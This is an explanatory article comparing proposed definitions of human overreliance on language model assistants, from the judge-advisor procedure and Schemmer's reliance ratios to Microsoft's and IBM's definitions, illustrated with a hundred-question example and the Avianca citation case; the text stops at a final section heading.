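# Redefinitions of overreliance proposed for language model assistants

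## What overreliance meant before language model assistants, and why it was reconsidered

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means relying on an AI system when one should not, or more than one should. Underreliance means not relying on it when one should, and researchers call reliance that avoids both faults appropriate. Most studies have defined overreliance as accepting a wrong output. That definition suits systems that give one recommendation at a time, such as a program that labels a medical scan as cancerous or healthy. It suits language model assistants such as ChatGPT less well, because they answer in paragraphs and hold conversations. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to revise or replace the definition.

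The proposals differ on what "should" means. Outcome-based definitions depend on whether the output, or the result of using it, turned out right, while process-based definitions depend on how the user came to accept the output, whatever happened afterwards. The definition of reliance itself is much less disputed and is older than chatbots.

### Reliance and trust

In research on AI, reliance is the observable act of using an AI output in one's own answer or decision, as when a doctor records the diagnosis that a program proposed or a programmer keeps a suggested line of code. Trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is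 vulnerable. In their model, which they took from social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

People do not always rely on what they trust. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on what they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, imagine a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Another customer might trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation as mistaken.

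A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether anyone overrelied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of them also collected ratings of trust, confidence or similar attitudes, but the review concludes that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely appropriately. A participant can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

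In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance from overdependence. They use "overreliance" for failures of judgement in particular instances and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the machine for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. The definitions compared here concern overreliance.

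### Misuse and disuse

Much of the older vocabulary comes from the study of cockpits, control rooms and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used four terms to describe how people deal with automation. "Use" was the voluntary act of switching automation on or off. "Misuse" was overreliance, which they linked to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" was underuse, and they traced much of it to false alarms. If a danger is rare and designers set the alarm to miss almost nothing, most alarms will be false, and operators will learn to ignore them. "Abuse" was the automation of a task by designers and managers without due regard for how it affects the people who still work with the machine.

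Lee and See adopted the terms misuse and disuse, and illustrated misuse with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See described operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

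The early literature was vague about what counted as appropriate reliance, perhaps because no definition is needed to see that the crew of a ship that has run aground should have stepped in sooner. Lee and See describe misuse as relying on automation "inappropriately", but Schemmer and colleagues point out that Lee and See never explicitly define appropriate reliance and only give examples of its failure. Misuse and disuse name two directions in which a person can go wrong, but neither term provides a rule for deciding whether someone went wrong when there was no accident.

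### The judge-advisor experiment

The psychology of advice provided a way to test individual decisions. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced an experimental setup in which one person, the judge, is responsible for a decision and another, the advisor, offers advice on it. Usually, the judge first answers alone, then receives the advice, then gives a final answer, which may match the first answer, match the advice or fall somewhere between.

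AI researchers kept the procedure but replaced the advisor with a program. A participant might judge whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, see the program's verdict, and decide again. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge of such studies to around 2020 and note that most used models that predict a single label. The procedure is still standard. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer both before and after the advice. Only four showed the advice together with the task, and some of those were in papers that also used the two-step version.

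The unaided first answer matters because, without it, researchers can't tell whether a participant whose final answer matches the program's adopted that answer or already held it. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the program led a competent person into a mistake or the person would have made the same mistake alone. Each trial then consists of a first answer, advice, and a final answer. Each of these can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. Several of the definitions discussed later amount to different ways of sorting these combinations.

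The procedure also gives rise to several measures of how much people rely, as distinct from how well. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changes their answer to follow it. For numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

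Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, is told 500 by an advisor and settles on 430 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. None of these measures takes the correct answer into account, so none can show that a person relied too much. To judge that, experimenters use the answer key, which seems to provide the missing standard that participants should have followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

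### What a conversational answer changes

That standard makes four assumptions, and a long answer from a language model can violate each of them. The first is that the advisor gives one recommendation. A model asked to choose between two options may argue for both, decline to choose, or pick one with heavy qualifications, and Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts the model's argument but takes the other option has relied on it. The second is that someone has the correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth, but advice about a career or a marriage has no answer key. The third is that the output is wholly right or wholly wrong, but several paragraphs of text often mix the two, and a reader can accept one sentence and reject the next. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, found the second and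 third assumptions in most studies and thought them doubtful for generative AI. The fourth is that the user makes a single decision, with their own view recorded beforehand. In a conversation, the user asks, rephrases and builds on earlier replies while the model's wording and framing influence their thinking, so no independent first answer is left to compare with the last.

Many questions that people ask assistants have one checkable answer, and for those Ibrahim and colleagues accept that researchers can still score reliance against the truth. Several early experiments with language models asked participants only whether a factual statement was true or false, which kept the old measures usable but looked little like ordinary use. Lee and See had already conceded in 2004, before language model assistants, that treating reliance as either on or off was a simplification, which they adopted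 because it made misuse and disuse easier to discuss.

Still, the meaning of "overreliance" has become unsettled, sometimes within a single paper. Ibrahim and colleagues first describe it as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. When they sort 1,339 reported AI incidents, however, they count a case as overreliance if people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Accepting a wrong answer after a thorough check fits part of the first definition but not the second. Accepting a right answer without checking it seems to fit only the second, although such cases will hardly ever appear in a database of incidents.

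### The hundred questions

Such differences are easier to see in examples, so the following sections apply every definition to the same three invented cases. The first case involves only arithmetic.

A user has 100 yes/no questions to answer. On each one, the user settles on an answer before seeing the assistant's, then submits the assistant's answer without checking it. The correct answers are known, and they divide the questions as follows.

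| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's first answer right | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| User's first answer wrong | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user would have scored 60 alone. The assistant scores 90, and so does the user who copies it. Because each question allows only two answers, the user and the assistant agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 62 questions. They disagree on the other 38, where copying the assistant corrects a wrong answer 34 times and replaces a right answer with a wrong one 4 times. A user who could tell which of the two was right at each disagreement would have scored 94. Both are wrong on the remaining 6 questions, so no way of choosing between their answers would have got those right.

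The example meets all four assumptions that conversation breaks: each question has one recommendation, there is an answer key, no output is partly right, and the user makes a single decision with their first answer on record. If two definitions disagree about this user, the messiness of chatbot prose cannot be the reason. The example does not specify whether the user knew the assistant's record beforehand, how long a check would have taken, or whether anything about the 4 questions could have put the user on guard, and some definitions depend on these facts.

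### Two lawyers

The other two cases concern luck and are based on a real event. On 1 March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a submission in a federal court in New York that cited nonexistent judicial decisions. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine, and quoted from excerpts without having the full text of any decision it produced. He testified that it never occurred to him that the cases could be made up. A colleague read the submission for style and signed it without looking up any of the authorities it cited. The lawyers later acknowledged that ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions.

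The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for failing to ensure the accuracy of their own filing, and for standing by the cases over the following weeks, after both the airline and the court had questioned them. The federal rule he applied covers a lawyer's preparation as well as the truth of what is filed. By presenting a document, a lawyer certifies that its legal contentions are warranted to the best of their knowledge, formed after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances".

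That filing combined a missing check with a false result, but either can occur without the other, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a careless lawyer asks an assistant for precedents, pastes the citations into a brief and files it without reading any of them. Every citation is real and supports the point for which the brief cites it. In the second, a careful lawyer looks up each of the assistant's citations in a legal database, reads the decision and checks that it still stands. One error remains because the database has not yet recorded that a higher court overturned one of the rulings.

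Outcome luck is the part of a result that a person could not have foreseen or controlled when deciding. The careless lawyer was lucky in this sense, and the careful one was unlucky. The careless lawyer would have acted the same way up to filing even if the assistant had invented one of the citations.

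## Overreliance as accepting incorrect output

The most common definition of overreliance is accepting incorrect output. In *Overreliance on AI*, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) write that overreliance occurs when users start "accepting incorrect AI outputs". Because this definition depends only on whether the output was right, the careful lawyer overrelied once, on the overturned ruling, and the careless lawyer did not overrely at all.

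Papers on language models have kept this definition with small changes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, describe the danger as people relying on erroneous responses "as if they were correct". The added words exclude cases where someone uses a wrong output without assuming it is correct, such as when a programmer treats faulty generated code as a rough draft and repairs it.

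### Several standards in one report

Passi and colleagues start from the same standard in their 2024 synthesis of about 50 papers on generative AI. They describe appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, and they sort users' responses into four categories on that basis. The table below shows the count in each category for the user who submitted the assistant's answer to all hundred questions.

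| | User accepts output | User rejects output |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct | Correct AI reliance: 90 | Underreliance: 0 |
| Output incorrect | Overreliance: 10 | Correct self-reliance: 0 |

In 4 of the 10 cases of overreliance, the user first had the right answer and gave it up. In the other 6, the user had already chosen the same wrong answer as the assistant, so copying it did no harm. The table does not distinguish these two kinds because it does not record the user's first answer, unlike the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, which the synthesis also restates. The table's standard is also very demanding. A user who met it perfectly would score 100, while a user who always knew whether to believe the assistant or themselves would score 94.

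Passi and colleagues add a cause to the definition of overreliance. They say it happens when users accept incorrect outputs because they underestimate their own performance or overestimate the system's.

How many of the 10 cases count as overreliance depends on what "performance" means, which the synthesis does not specify. If it means accuracy over many questions, a user who knew that they would score about 60 and the assistant about 90 misjudged neither, so there was no overreliance. If it means performance on the question at hand, the user overestimated the assistant on each of the 10 questions by taking a wrong answer for a right one, so the count is 10 again. The second reading makes the cause almost redundant, because nearly everyone who accepts a wrong answer thinks it is right. The first fits the synthesis better, since Passi and colleagues emphasize whether users accurately understand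 what a system can and cannot do.

Even on the first reading, it can be hard to establish that a misjudgement led to the acceptance. Suppose the user copied the assistant's answers because they thought it was 99% accurate, when it was actually 90% accurate. Someone who knew the true figure would probably have copied the answers too, because 90 is still far above 60. An experimenter applying the definition strictly would have to record what each participant believed about both accuracy rates and work out what they would have done with correct beliefs. The experimenter needs only the output, the participant's response and the answer key to fill in the table.

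Passi and colleagues then call grading reliance by its outcome "ineffective" for generative AI. They suggest that it may be better to ask whether one would expect the AI to outperform the user, an idea they take from Fok and Weld. By that standard, a user who scores 60 does well to copy an assistant that scores 90, even on the 10 questions the assistant gets wrong, so none of those 10 counts as overreliance.

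Their reason is that generative systems often produce answers that nobody can readily score or that are only partly correct. Expected correctness partly helps with answers that nobody can score, because a user can still form an expectation about them, but a well-founded expectation usually has to come from earlier answers that someone did score. Expected correctness does little for partly correct answers. If an answer mixes true and false sentences, deciding whether a user should have expected it to be correct is no easier than deciding whether it was.

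The synthesis also includes a fourth test, which Passi and colleagues recommend as more practical. They count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. The copying user scores 90, which is higher than the 60 they would have scored alone but only equals the assistant's score. The user's reliance therefore fails the test, although the test does not show whether they relied too much or too little.

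Passi and colleagues lean towards judging overreliance on generative AI by expected performance, but they still use correctness in their summary and table. Two readers could therefore cite the same report and disagree about whether a user is overreliant, if one took the definition from the summary and the other took it from the discussion.

### From "incorrect" to "incorrect or incomplete"

Microsoft's other statements from 2024 still defined overreliance by correctness but defined underreliance more loosely. The *Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative* (2024) described overreliance as over-trusting outputs and accepting them even when they are incorrect. It described underreliance as not accepting outputs, or not using AI systems, "even when they perform well", a phrase that could refer to a system's general record rather than a single answer.

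A few months later, Vorvoreanu (2024) widened the first half of the definition to outputs that are "incorrect or incomplete" in a short talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*. Vorvoreanu, who leads user research at Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics, pointed out that many products carry a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, and that people seem to have learned this. The notice does not mention that content might be incomplete, so users may never realise that something important is missing. An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement because users have no statement to question.

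Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025) used the wider wording as the basis of a guide for product teams, the technical report *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*. The text of the framework, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs, "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". In the 2024 synthesis, the cause was the user misjudging someone's performance, whereas here it is a design that makes errors hard to see. Because the definition says "typically", a case can count as overreliance without this cause. For the hundred questions, the total is again 10, since every answer is yes or no and none can be incomplete.

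The word "incomplete" needs a limit, because every answer leaves something out. Microsoft doesn't state one explicitly, but an example in its framework suggests where it might lie. In the example, people who are new to their jobs make costly decisions because the business documents a product generated are missing information. On this reading, an omission matters if the missing information would have changed what the user did. This could reverse the conclusion about the careless lawyer. All the citations were real and supported the brief, but if the assistant left out a contrary decision that would have changed the lawyer's argument, the lawyer accepted an incomplete output.

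Microsoft's list of mistakes that teams should look for also includes correct responses that do not address what the user wanted. An accurate summary of the wrong contract would be an example. What counts as a mistake here depends on the user's purpose as well as the facts, so a team could not identify every such mistake by comparing the output with an answer key.

The framework does not settle which of the earlier standards should prevail. It repeats the aim of helping users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, and does not discuss expected correctness. It does avoid some of the problems that led Passi and colleagues to look for an alternative. It covers only content grounded in a reliable data source, such as a specialist database or web search results, so there is usually something to check an answer against. It also adds "incomplete", so an answer can be faulty without containing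 a false statement. But the choice is still between accepting and rejecting, whereas a sensible user given an accurate summary that lacks one important fact would keep the summary and add the fact.

In a companion report, *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) call overreliance a complex phenomenon and refer readers to their earlier syntheses for an explanation. For generative AI, the earlier synthesis is the 2024 report, so its competing standards remain unresolved.

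Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a page of design guidance, addresses overreliance by telling the company's designers to frame output as potentially incomplete, make sources easy to check, and never present output as sufficient without verification. These instructions concern whether users check an output before accepting it, while the framework's definition concerns whether the output they accept is correct.

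### IBM's "likely incorrect"

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) is a catalogue of risks that IBM uses with companies considering whether to deploy AI. It defines over-reliance as putting too much trust in a model and accepting output that is "likely incorrect". Microsoft's definition does not include the word "likely", which changes which cases count as over-reliance.

Read literally, IBM's wording makes overreliance depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong. In the hundred questions the assistant is right 90% of the time, so without further information none of its answers is likely to be wrong. Even on the 38 questions where the user and the assistant disagree, the assistant is right on 34, or 89%. Under this wording, the user therefore does not overrely on the assistant, unless something about particular questions, such as a warning or an obvious contradiction, should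 have lowered the user's confidence in the answers.

The result under IBM's wording depends on whose information determines what is likely. For a researcher who holds the answer key, the 10 wrong answers are certainly incorrect, so the count is the same as under Microsoft's wording. For a user who knows only the assistant's record, the count is zero. Bagehorn and colleagues do not specify the point of view, and may have meant only that wrong outputs are the ones to worry about. But if likelihood is judged from the user's position, the careless lawyer could count as overrelying even if the assistant had left nothing out. If the assistant were known to invent most of its citations, each one would have been likely incorrect when the lawyer pasted it in, even though all of them turned out to be real. The careful lawyer would not count as overrelying, because a ruling that a legal database lists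 as valid is probably valid.

IBM's standard also differs from the expected performance standard that Passi and colleagues favour, because it does not compare the assistant with the user. Suppose a rare disease has many possible causes, and an assistant names the right one 40% of the time while a doctor does so 20% of the time. The assistant's answer is likely incorrect, so a doctor who adopts it overrelies by IBM's wording, despite doubling the chance of being right. Now suppose a specialist who is right 95% of the time defers to an assistant that is right 70% of the time. This would not be overreliance, because the assistant's output is probably correct, even though deferring lowers the specialist's chance of being right.

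The entry by Bagehorn and colleagues is less careful about reliance itself. They write that reliance measures how much a person trusts, and potentially acts on, a model's output, which combines an attitude with an action. Their account of underreliance mentions only trust. A bank customer who follows an adviser without trusting them would be hard to classify under these definitions.

IBM's catalogue lists incomplete advice as a separate risk, in which a model gives advice without enough information and someone may be harmed by following it. Microsoft's concern is instead with what the answer leaves out. A patient who receives general dosage advice from a model that has no record of their allergies might face both problems.

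The catalogue's cross-references show that risk lists tie overreliance closely to faulty output. IBM's entry on hallucination, the production of false or unfounded content by a model, lists two related risks: "confabulation", from the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and "overreliance", from an earlier version of the top ten risks for language model applications published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Although hallucination is a fault in a model's output and overreliance is something a person does, pairing them makes sense if overreliance means accepting incorrect output, because a person can then overrely only when the system has made a mistake.

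### Why researchers and companies use it

The definition is appealing partly because applying it requires so little information. An experimenter can plant wrong answers among right ones and count how many people accept them, without asking what anyone believed or how carefully they thought. Passi and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Goyal and colleagues on question-answering systems. Participants agreed with 61% of the system's incorrect answers when they saw no background information, and with 47% when they did. The difference is easy to interpret and to compare with the effects of other remedies.

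Such figures depend on which questions are counted in the denominator. The user in the hundred questions overrelied on 10% of all questions, or on 100% of those the assistant got wrong. If the assistant improved until it answered 99 questions correctly, the same user, still copying everything, would overrely on 1% of all questions but still on 100% of those with wrong answers. An observer who saw only the first rate fall might conclude that the user had become more discerning. The rate among wrong answers is a better guide to how people behave when an output is wrong, while the rate among all questions is closer to how much damage they suffer.

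The more serious argument for the definition is its link to harm. Passi and Vorvoreanu note that policymakers and practitioners call for human oversight of AI, which makes users the last line of defence against its failures. Anyone who relies on human reviewers in this way wants to know how many incorrect outputs they accept. A patient who receives the wrong drug is harmed however carefully the doctor checked the recommendation. Microsoft's framework addresses the same concern by having product teams estimate how often mistakes occur, how hard they are to detect and what happens when users accept them. A count that also included accepted correct outputs would be less useful to these teams for estimating their losses.

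### Ground truth and luck

Critics of the definition can start from Microsoft's own doubts about ground truth, since researchers cannot count accepted errors without knowing which outputs were wrong. A defender could reply that this makes overreliance hard to measure but does not make the definition wrong. A doctor who accepts a mistaken diagnosis has accepted an incorrect output, even if nobody discovers the mistake for years. This reply seems right wherever there is a fact to discover, but it does not help with advice on questions that may never have a correct answer, such as whether to leave a marriage.

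One possible fix is to replace correctness with a broader standard. In the lecture slides *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao describes appropriate reliance as adopting an output when and only when it is "correct/desirable/'good'", and labels the rows of the familiar four-part table "good" and "bad". The definition then applies to poems, plans and personal advice. But it loses some of its simplicity, because two judges who agree about what the user did may disagree about whether the output was good, and therefore about whether the user overrelied.

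Researchers can handle partly correct answers more mechanically, by dividing a long answer into separate claims and scoring whether the user accepts each one. A user who accepts nine true claims and one false one has then overrelied once, even though the answer as a whole is neither correct nor incorrect. This method misses answers that mislead by omission, since every claim in them may be true. Microsoft's addition of "incomplete" to the definition covers those answers, but it requires a judgement about what they should have included.

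None of these fixes accounts for luck. The careless lawyer pasted in citations without reading them, but they were all correct, so this counts as correct AI reliance, just as it would after a thorough check. The careful lawyer looked up everything but still accepted one incorrect output, which counts as overreliance. A firm that used these two results to decide who needs training would choose the careful lawyer.

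Adding the cause from the 2024 synthesis solves only half of this problem. The careful lawyer may have judged the assistant's abilities accurately and accepted the overturned ruling because the database was out of date, in which case the definition no longer counts this as overreliance. The careless lawyer may have greatly overestimated the assistant, but this never led to accepting an incorrect output. The definition already excluded that case, and adding a condition can only exclude more cases.

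Defenders can answer that no one should judge a person by a single brief. Over a hundred briefs, the careless lawyer will probably file some invented citations and the careful lawyer very few, so the counts will reflect their habits. Experimenters get the same effect more quickly by showing every participant some wrong outputs. But counting accepted errors works only if errors are common enough to show up. If an assistant is wrong once in ten thousand answers, a person could copy everything for years before accepting a serious mistake. Microsoft warns product teams that rare mistakes may be harder to detect and that the impact of overreliance may be high even when mistakes are infrequent.

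Another reply separates overreliance from the risk of it, as in the framework's guidance to teams that the risk is high if outputs are hard to verify. The careless lawyer then ran a high risk of overreliance but did not overrely. This distinction is consistent, and it lets Microsoft encourage checking while defining overreliance by whether the accepted output is correct. Vorvoreanu reports that people are generally not inclined to verify AI outputs, which on this view is a cause of overreliance rather than an instance of it.

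If overreliance means accepting incorrect output, a careful lawyer overrelies whenever an error gets past them, even after the kind of reasonable inquiry that the court in the Avianca case required. A defender of the definition can reply that the word merely records the error and implies no blame, but then it no longer means relying more than one should. The definition also doesn't cover what a careless lawyer does wrong by accepting correct output without checking it. Calling this a risk of overreliance leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A lawyer cannot check every citation against every source, and the instruction to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones doesn't help them decide when to stop, since anyone who could already follow it would have no need to check.

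## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The instruction to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones does not take into account what the user thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues define overreliance as switching from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Of the 10 errors that the user accepts in the hundred questions, they would count only the 4 that replaced a right answer, because the user had already made the other 6. The definition is still outcome-based, because it needs an answer key, but it covers only errors that the person would have avoided without the advice.

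### The eight combinations

Schemmer and colleagues name four of the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. They leave out the four in which the user and the AI agree from the start. The last column shows how the hundred questions are distributed when the user copies every answer the AI gives.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | Hundred questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
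| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | 56 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted | 0 |

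Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for the omissions. If the user's first answer, the AI's advice, and the user's final answer all match, an observer cannot tell whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer differs from both the first answer and the advice, the user has followed neither. For example, the assistant's reasoning might help a user notice and correct a mistake that both of them made. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration, which matters for how well the pair performs but is not reliance.

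The omissions matter because agreement can also change what people do. A doctor who suspects pneumonia might normally order an X-ray to make sure, but skip it because a program suggests pneumonia too. If both are wrong, the program has helped the mistake go uncorrected, even though the doctor's answer never changed. Some of the 6 shared errors in the hundred questions could be like this, and the definition would exclude them.

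### The two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four remaining combinations into two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people take advice that would correct them:

RAIR = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong:

RSR = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

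Each bracketed description stands for the number of cases that fit it. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and Schemmer and colleagues call the pair (RSR; RAIR) the "appropriateness of reliance". A person who always sided with whichever answer was right would reach (1; 1), which they expect to remain a theoretical goal. In the hundred questions, RAIR is 34/34, or 1, and RSR is 0/4, or 0.

The two ratios need to be read together. Someone who ignores the assistant completely has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who copies everything has the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement will get about 0.5 on both. In all three cases the ratios add up to 1, because the person switches just as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A sum above 1 means that the person was more likely to switch when the advice was right. This separates how often people rely on the assistant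 from how well they tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bases its own definition on this distinction.

A high RSR alone can therefore be misleading. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, calculated both ratios from two published experiments in which people made 24 judgements each, 5 of them with misleading advice. In the art experiment, the average RAIR was 0.306 and the average RSR was 0.666. In the dermatology experiment, whose participants averaged 15.5 years of experience in the field, the figures were 0.100 and 0.851. The dermatology participants had the higher RSR, but they rarely took any advice, good or bad. They switched in about 15% of the cases where switching made them wrong and in 10% of those where it made them right.

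Those averages are also based on very few cases per person. Participants' initial answers were right on about half of the 5 judgements with misleading advice, so a typical person's RSR depended on two or three decisions. Liu reports a person's ratio only if its denominator is above zero, since someone whose initial answer was never right when the AI was wrong has no RSR. Similarly, only 4 of the hundred questions count towards RSR, so catching a single error would raise it from 0 to 0.25.

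Liu calls RAIR and RSR process measures because they describe what people did with the advice, not how well people performed in the end. But they don't capture the process by which a person came to accept an output. A user who checks a source and a user who guesses get the same credit for keeping a right answer, although lucky guesses should average out over many questions.

### Appropriate reliance as a yes or no

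The ratios do not indicate how high a score is high enough. Schemmer and colleagues think this should depend on the task and on what people want from it, and they mention that ethical or legal requirements could set the standard. For performance, they choose complementary team performance, the better-than-either-alone test that Microsoft later recommended:

appropriate reliance = 1 if P(human with AI) > max(P(human), P(AI)), and 0 otherwise

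P is performance, such as the share of correct answers. The user who copies everything fails the test because their score of 90 only equals the assistant's.

The yes/no definition can rank people differently from the ratios. Suppose Ana takes all 34 corrections the assistant offers and rejects one of the 4 answers that would mislead her. She scores 91, so she relies appropriately under the yes/no definition, even though her RSR is only 0.25. Ben rejects all 4 misleading answers but also turns down 4 of the 34 corrections. His RSR is 1 and his RAIR is 0.88, but he scores 90, so he does not rely appropriately.

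Schemmer and colleagues express the trade-off as an inequality. If nothing changes where the user and the AI agree, the pair beats the AI when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong (4 here), and CA is the number where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right (34). The left side is the number of AI errors the user prevents, and the right side is the number of corrections the user rejects. With these numbers, a user who rejects about 12% of the corrections loses as much as they could gain by catching every error.

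The inequality gets harder to satisfy as the assistant improves. If the assistant answered all hundred questions correctly, a person who copied it would also score 100 and so could not beat it, which means that relying on even a perfect assistant would not count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues recognise that a pair can outperform both members only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. When a person does worse than the AI and scores low on both ratios, they recommend always favouring the AI's advice. This is sensible, but relying on the AI in this way does not count as appropriate under their definition.

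### Systematic and random errors

Whether a user can do better than always following an accurate assistant depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can identify, from random errors, which do not. If an assistant often went wrong on questions about leap years, an observant user could learn to answer those alone. If its errors were random, the user could not tell from a question when to distrust it. In that case, Schemmer and colleagues write, people who want the best performance should always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate.

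Suppose the 4 misleading answers in the hundred questions were random errors. The user then followed the best available policy by copying every answer. By the definition, they still overrelied 4 times, their RSR is 0, and their reliance is not appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this conflict by limiting their article to tasks in which a significant share of cases involve systematic errors, and they accept that random errors will lower people's ratios. But a low RSR is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error the AI made, since it could mean that users missed an obvious pattern or that there was no pattern to find.

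When an AI's errors follow a pattern, users do not necessarily learn it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided, with advice from an AI, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases, which skewed its advice towards dengue. Although the skew was systematic, it disrupted participants' ability to adjust their reliance to the AI's performance. With the version trained on balanced data, participants' reliance became more appropriate over time.

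### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in an online experiment with 200 participants, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, deciding on each review first alone and then with advice from a text classifier. Half of the participants saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced it. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the experimenters selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. They told participants roughly how the classifier worked but not how accurate it was.

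| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The rise in RAIR was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance. They argue that if participants had simply followed more advice, whether correct or incorrect, RSR would also have fallen significantly. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning that they followed more of both its correct and its incorrect advice.

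Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in 29.59% of the cases where it would correct them (the RAIR) and in 28.13% of those where it would mislead them. The second rate corresponds to an RSR of 71.87%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the two switching rates are so close that they suggest participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong and mostly kept their first answers. With explanations, the rates were 38.87% and 30.55%, so these participants showed some discernment.

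Neither group achieved complementary team performance. Participants without explanations ended up with 53.94% accuracy, higher than the AI's 50% but lower than their own unaided accuracy. Those with explanations averaged 56.30%, higher than both the AI and their unaided accuracy of 53.85%. Schemmer and colleagues did not count this as complementary because the improvement over unaided accuracy was not statistically significant. Their formula does not require significance, and a larger sample with the same averages could have changed their conclusion.

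The choice of reviews also affects whether people do better than the classifier alone. If the classifier had been right on 86% of the reviews, its usual accuracy, people who accepted only 39% of its corrections would almost certainly have done worse than it did. The two ratios are less sensitive to this choice because one covers only cases where the advice was right and the other only cases where it was wrong.

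The benefit of explanations may not extend to other tasks. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compared highlighted features, examples and a combination of the two with 274 participants. They found no evidence that any of these improved reliance over advice without an explanation, and participants who saw examples relied more on wrong advice.

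### Microsoft's different denominators

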